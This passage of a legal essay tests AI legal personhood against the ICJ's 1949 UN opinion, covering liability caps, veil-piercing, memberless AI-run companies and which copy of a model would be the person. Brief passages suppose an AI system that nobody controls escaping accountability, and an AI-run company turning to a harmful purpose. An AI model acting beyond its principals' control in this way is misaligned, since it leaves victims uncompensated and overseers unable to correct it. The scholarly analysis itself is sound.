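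Under Brensing's proposal, a parent company under human control would be liable, so someone other than the AI legal person would have to pay. The House of Lords could find no such obligation on anyone else in the 1972 order. A similar rule would have solved the creditors' problem almost completely, since the Council's member states could afford its debts. But making the parent liable would also remove the cap on losses, which was the hospital's main reason for wanting a separate legal person. The parent could also run short of money, so the law would have to require it to hold its own capital or insurance.

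The remaining condition is veil-piercing, in which a court looks past an artificial person to the people or states behind it. Bryson and her co-authors contrast the Tin Council case with a 1926 arbitration over money owed to the Cayuga, a Native American nation. The Cayuga had legal personality in New York but not under international law, so the tribunal looked behind the nation and dealt with its individual members. It could do this because the treaty that established it required it to apply equity, meaning general principles of fairness. The judges in the Tin Council case had no such instruction.

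A legislature could write a veil-piercing rule into the grant of personhood and name the cases in which it applies, such as when an owner drains the agent's fund or lets its insurance lapse. The cases should be named because judges are reluctant to pierce the veil even where the law allows it. The rule would deter the deliberate use of AI systems as liability shields, but it would not help a victim when the owner had behaved properly and the agent owed more than it had.

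Together, these conditions would have prevented most of the problems the tin creditors and the Haitian victims faced. They would also make the AI system's personhood much less attractive to its owner.

### When no human directs the system

Two of the conditions depend on there being someone behind the AI system. A court cannot pierce the veil to reach an owner who does not exist, and a parent company that has dissolved cannot pay. Bryson and her co-authors stress that companies and international organizations are different because they have other legal persons behind them by design. They also ask who would represent such a system in a dispute. It could perhaps hire a lawyer, but once its money ran out, it could not in practice be made to answer for harm. The law can still demand an apology from a bankrupt human, or in some cases imprison them, but neither sanction means much for software.

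Capital and insurance would protect victims for a while, since neither requires anyone to be in control when the harm occurs. But somebody has to renew the policy and receive legal claims. The law could require a registered human representative. It could also end the system's legal status if that person disappeared or the insurance lapsed, with the remaining money going to creditors. This would stop the system from making new contracts in its own name, but would not stop the software from running.

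Anyone the system harmed after that would be in the same position as if it had never been a legal person, so personhood would not close the responsibility gap for them. This is a problem for supporters of personhood, because their best example of why existing law is inadequate is a system that nobody controls. A public compensation fund, paid for by a levy on AI developers, would help these victims more and would not require the system to be a legal person.

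### Bryson's restatement of 2026

In 2017 Bryson and her co-authors allowed that very careful planning might produce ways of holding robots to their duties. Bryson took a harder line in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* in May 2026, writing that no one can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and that giving legal personhood to any artefact would therefore "break justice and democracy".

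This does not follow for functional personhood, which does not assume that the AI system is anyone's peer. The UN, for example, is a legal person without being a human being's peer.

Bryson makes a better argument about copying, warning that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". She regards the large foundation models, which are harder to replicate, as corporate infrastructure. An owner could set up a thousand purchasing agents, each with a small fund, and abandon any that ran up debts while the others kept trading. Business owners can already do something similar with subsidiaries, but copying software is cheaper and faster. A legislature could require all agents with the same owner to share one insurance policy and one pool of capital, but this would work only as long as the owner could be identified.

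## Whether AI systems resemble the United Nations in the ways the Court relied on

An AI system can be copied, which is only one of the ways it differs from the UN. The International Court of Justice based its 1949 opinion on particular facts about the UN, and its reasoning applies to AI systems only to the extent that similar facts are true of them.

### Who has given AI systems rights

The judges based the UN's legal personality on what its founders had done. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice's opinion on a request from the World Health Organization (WHO), describes the founding treaties of international organizations in general as a particular type of treaty, which creates new legal subjects "endowed with a certain autonomy" and entrusts them with common goals.

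Nobody has done this for AI. The European Parliament came closest in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The request met strong resistance. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts backed a 2018 open letter against the idea. Chesterman notes that an April 2020 draft report of the Parliament on AI-generated works opposed giving AI personality of any kind. That October, the full Parliament stated in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems did not need legal personality.

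Some US states have gone further and denied AI personhood by statute, including Idaho (Section 5-346 of the Idaho Code) and Utah (H.B. 249, passed in 2024). Alexander and colleagues point out that the Utah law uses "legal person" in the broad sense that includes companies. It therefore rules out a narrow functional status for AI systems as well as human-like rights. Alexander and colleagues also found that in 2025 AI systems were legal objects wherever the law had addressed the question. This was still true in 2026, when Chesterman described them as "tools and property".

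A supporter of AI personhood might try to repeat the Court's method of inferring personality from rights that the UN already had. Some statutes describe AI systems as if they were actors, but they give those systems no rights or duties of their own, so a court would have nothing to infer personality from. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, covers a system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", but it attributes every such decision to a human being or a company.

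The better reply is that a legislature can supply what is missing, and one legislature might be enough. Chesterman expects that if one state recognized an AI system as a person, others would probably follow, and cites a 1991 case in which an English court accepted the legal personality of an Indian temple. This is a modest domestic counterpart to objective personality, and it did not require fifty states to act together. A court in Utah would have trouble following the English example, however, so an AI agent could be a person in one state and property in another.

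Only a statute that names the new legal person and sets out its powers would settle the question of AI personhood. The 1949 opinion could help a court interpret such a statute but cannot replace one.

### What would limit a general-purpose model

The WHO case shows that an organization's function can limit what it may do. In 1993 the WHO's assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. Its assembly cited several of the WHO's functions, including a power to take "all necessary action" to attain its objectives.

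The Court refused, by 11 votes to 3, to give the WHO an opinion on whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons. It found the question too loosely connected to the WHO's functions, reasoning that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use was lawful. It relied on the "principle of speciality", under which an international organization has only the powers that suit the purposes its founders gave it.

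On the same day, the Court answered a similar question about nuclear weapons from the UN General Assembly. The Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) contrasts the UN, which has powers of general scope, with specialized organizations, which have "sectorial powers". Function therefore limited a health agency much more than it limited the UN.

A general-purpose AI model is more like the UN in this respect but, unlike the UN, it has no charter. The same model may translate a lease for one customer and plan a delivery route for another. Its developer can forbid some uses, but a list of forbidden uses does not state a purpose from which a court could infer the model's powers.

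Supporters could answer this by attaching the purpose to each deployment instead of to the model. The hospital's purchasing agent would then resemble the WHO more than the UN. The 1996 opinion gives this approach some support, because even a clause about "all necessary action" did not let the WHO take on a question outside its field. That result is also some evidence that implied powers need not keep growing.

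But the limit held because an independent court applied it to the WHO's request before giving any answer, even though the WHO's own assembly had already voted for the request. The purchasing agent would place orders all day without a judge reviewing them. If it ordered an X-ray machine, which is not on its list, either the supplier or the fund would have to bear the loss.

Existing law offers a choice of rules for such a case. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, explains that if a court treats an AI system as a mere tool, its owner is most likely bound by any contract the system makes. If the court treats the system as a representative, a contract outside its authority might not be valid. A deployment charter would have to choose between these rules. A trial could test whether such charters work by recording how often agents acted outside their purpose and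 whether suppliers could tell from a public register that they had.

### Whether an artificial person needs human members

Chesterman argues that artificial persons are typically groups of human beings. A company is made up of people and acts through them, whereas people make an AI system but are not part of it. In his 2026 chapter, he adds that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to its human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. He concludes that most states could give AI legal personality and none has to, but that all should refrain for now.

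He argues mainly from companies and does not test his objection against the 1949 opinion, but the objection fits the opinion quite well. The UN's members are states, which have governments and populations, and the judges divided over a power to protect the UN's human staff.

Alexander and colleagues argue that creating an artificial person always means appointing existing people to act for it. They think this holds even for the temples and rivers on Chesterman's list, which look like counterexamples. New Zealand's 2017 law on the Whanganui River, for example, set up governing bodies of Māori and government representatives, and Alexander and colleagues consider this organization, rather than the water, to be the legal person.

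Kurki gives the best reply. He imagines a foundation set up to preserve an old manuscript, with a board whose members care nothing about the manuscript. They can still assert the foundation's rights, because those rights come from the purpose its founders chose. If an AI system took over all the board's work, it could hold those rights in its role as the foundation's administrator. If the foundation replaced it with a newer system, the old one would lose those rights. Humans have to set the purpose, but on this view they need not be members or managers.

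The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to do this under existing US company law. A founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraws. A model statute lets such a company exist for up to ninety days without members, and Bayern argues that the founder can waive the time limit. Chesterman calls this reading of the law "somewhat tortured". Kurki takes no position on whether the reading is correct, but thinks the AI system would be a legal person if the arrangement worked. He adds that if the AI system then turned to a harmful purpose, it would probably be a moral mistake for the legal system to keep protecting it.

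Kurki holds that a company with many members is distinct from each of them, partly because no single member can normally close it. A company with one owner only gives that owner a second set of assets and debts. He compares an AI-run subsidiary that a bank can shut at will to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let a slave trade with, and concludes that the subsidiary is an extension of the bank. By the same test, the hospital's AI purchasing agent would be an extension of the hospital, whereas the UN is a person in its own right. Twelve hospitals could set up a joint purchasing body that passed this test and also had people behind it, as Chesterman wants. But the legal person would then be the joint body, and the AI system would be something like its chief executive.

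Part of this dispute is about what the term "legal person" should cover, and no evidence will settle that. The practical question is whether a court can find the people behind an AI-run entity as reliably as it can find a company's directors, which experience with AI-run companies could answer.

### Whether existing law is enough

If the UN had been unable to bring a claim in 1949, fifty-eight governments would have had to bring one jointly. Someone who cannot sue an AI system can usually sue the company that made it or uses it, which is far more practical.

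Contract law already handles deals made by software. Chesterman thinks courts can resolve problems such as mistakes without creating a new legal person. He cites *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case about trades between computer programs, in which Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known.

Alexander and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about harm caused by current systems. In US litigation over Toyota and Tesla cars, courts have treated the car as an object and examined the conduct of drivers, manufacturers and others in the supply chain. Strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, can help where a product is too complicated for a victim to show who was careless. The European Commission thought national rules based on fault were unsuited to AI, but the directive it proposed, and withdrew in early 2025, still placed liability on existing persons. Alexander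 and colleagues add that AI developers can already set up subsidiaries, and that moving liability to one does not help a victim when the developer does not seem to be at fault.

Supporters of AI personhood can fairly answer that the 1949 majority did not require the alternatives to be impossible. The dissenters pointed to other ways of protecting UN staff, which the majority thought too unreliable. People harmed by AI may face a similar difficulty if they have to prove a defect in a system that nobody can fully explain. But personhood would not make the defect easier to prove. A legislature willing to hold an AI system liable without proof of a defect can do the same to the manufacturer, which is more likely to have money.

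Promises made to an AI system are a more interesting case of need. Alexander and colleagues describe a 2025 pilot in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered incentives to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and donated to a charity of its "choosing". They suggest that if Claude could own assets, developers might have a more stable way to encourage good behaviour. Existing law has a gap here, because an object cannot enforce a promise. The need also resembles the 1949 majority's concern that UN agents should be able to count on protection. But a developer could make the same promise to a charity or a human trustee, who could enforce it in court. That arrangement would be enough unless AI systems behaved differently when they held the right themselves, which experiments could test.

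The argument for AI fails under Judge Hackworth's stricter test, because he would have implied powers only from express ones, and an AI system has none. Even if a statute gave the hospital's agent an express power to buy supplies, it would have few other powers under this test. Suppose glove prices doubled and the fund ran low. Under the majority's test, an agent with a duty to keep the hospital supplied might acquire an implied power to borrow. Hackworth's test would exclude this power, because the agent can buy supplies without credit. His rule seems safer, given the Tin Council's experience with borrowing.

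Court records would provide the best evidence on whether AI personhood is necessary. Supporters need cases in which an AI system caused harm, the victim had no good claim against the maker, owner or user, and compulsory insurance would not have paid. Such cases may yet appear, since Alexander and colleagues assessed the systems of 2025 and expect the balance to shift as AI becomes more autonomous.

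### Which AI system would be the person

The judges in 1949 did not have to ask which United Nations was bringing the claim, but identifying the claimant is a serious problem with AI. Alexander and colleagues ask which copy is the legal person if a developer runs many copies of a model. Does the model remain the same person after retraining? If a developer merges two systems, whose obligations survive? Even a single copy may run on servers in several countries.

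The UN has gained members and replaced its entire staff since 1949 without becoming a different organization, because its legal identity depends on its Charter and institutions, so change alone need not stop an AI system from being a legal person. It is harder to accommodate a system that runs as many copies at once. Suppose the hospital's agent runs as twenty copies, and two of them each order €120,000 worth of gloves on the same morning. If every copy is a person, the suppliers cannot tell which one owns the €200,000 fund. If the model is the person, it is also bound by the orders it places for every other customer.

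The sensible answer is to make the registered fund the legal person. Both orders would then bind the same fund, and the hospital would need a shared ledger that blocked the second order. Alexander and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage of "fictional personhood", the kind that companies have. Because the law creates a fictional person, its drafters can specify which software, hardware and outputs belong to it.

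Under this arrangement, the company is the legal person and the AI system is not. Alexander and colleagues compare the AI system to a grandfather who owns an art supply business. He is not identical to the business, and turning him into it makes no sense. But he can run the business because he is already a legal person, whereas an AI system would remain an object with no legal right to control the company built around it. This hardly matters to the hospital, which wants gloves, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hoped that functional personhood would give the AI system rights.

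Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity for some future AI systems. International lawyers use this term for recognizing someone who is already a person, as when a state registers a birth. Legal identity brings basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, that a state cannot withdraw for convenience. A company's rights are much less secure, since a court can dissolve the company or disregard its separate status and hold its owners liable.

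Alexander and colleagues base their argument on the coherence of the law and do not assume that AI systems have feelings. If people come to treat humanlike robots as partners, leave them money or try to free them, a legal system that classes the robots as property will run into contradictions. Incorporation would not remove these contradictions, any more than creating companies to control slaves would have ended slavery. Alexander and colleagues also reject limited personhood held by the AI system itself. In their view, lawmakers can create a status because it is useful or recognize a being for what it is, but they cannot coherently do both.

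The 1949 opinion concerns only legal status granted because it is useful, since the UN's rights depend on purposes that states gave it. It does not support the view that an AI system deserves rights for its own sake. Alexander and colleagues' argument does not count against a purchasing fund with its own assets and insurance, because they accept that fictional personhood could provide both.

Copies are a bigger problem for their own proposal than for the fund. They suggest that a state could issue an AI system an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate, but the certificate would have to identify one being, and the drafters could not settle which one just by stipulating it. They limit the proposal to suitably individuated systems but give no test for individuation. A robot with one body and its own memories might qualify. Twenty identical copies of a chatbot are much harder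 to count, and if they had a right to continued existence, it is unclear whether deleting nineteen of them would violate it.
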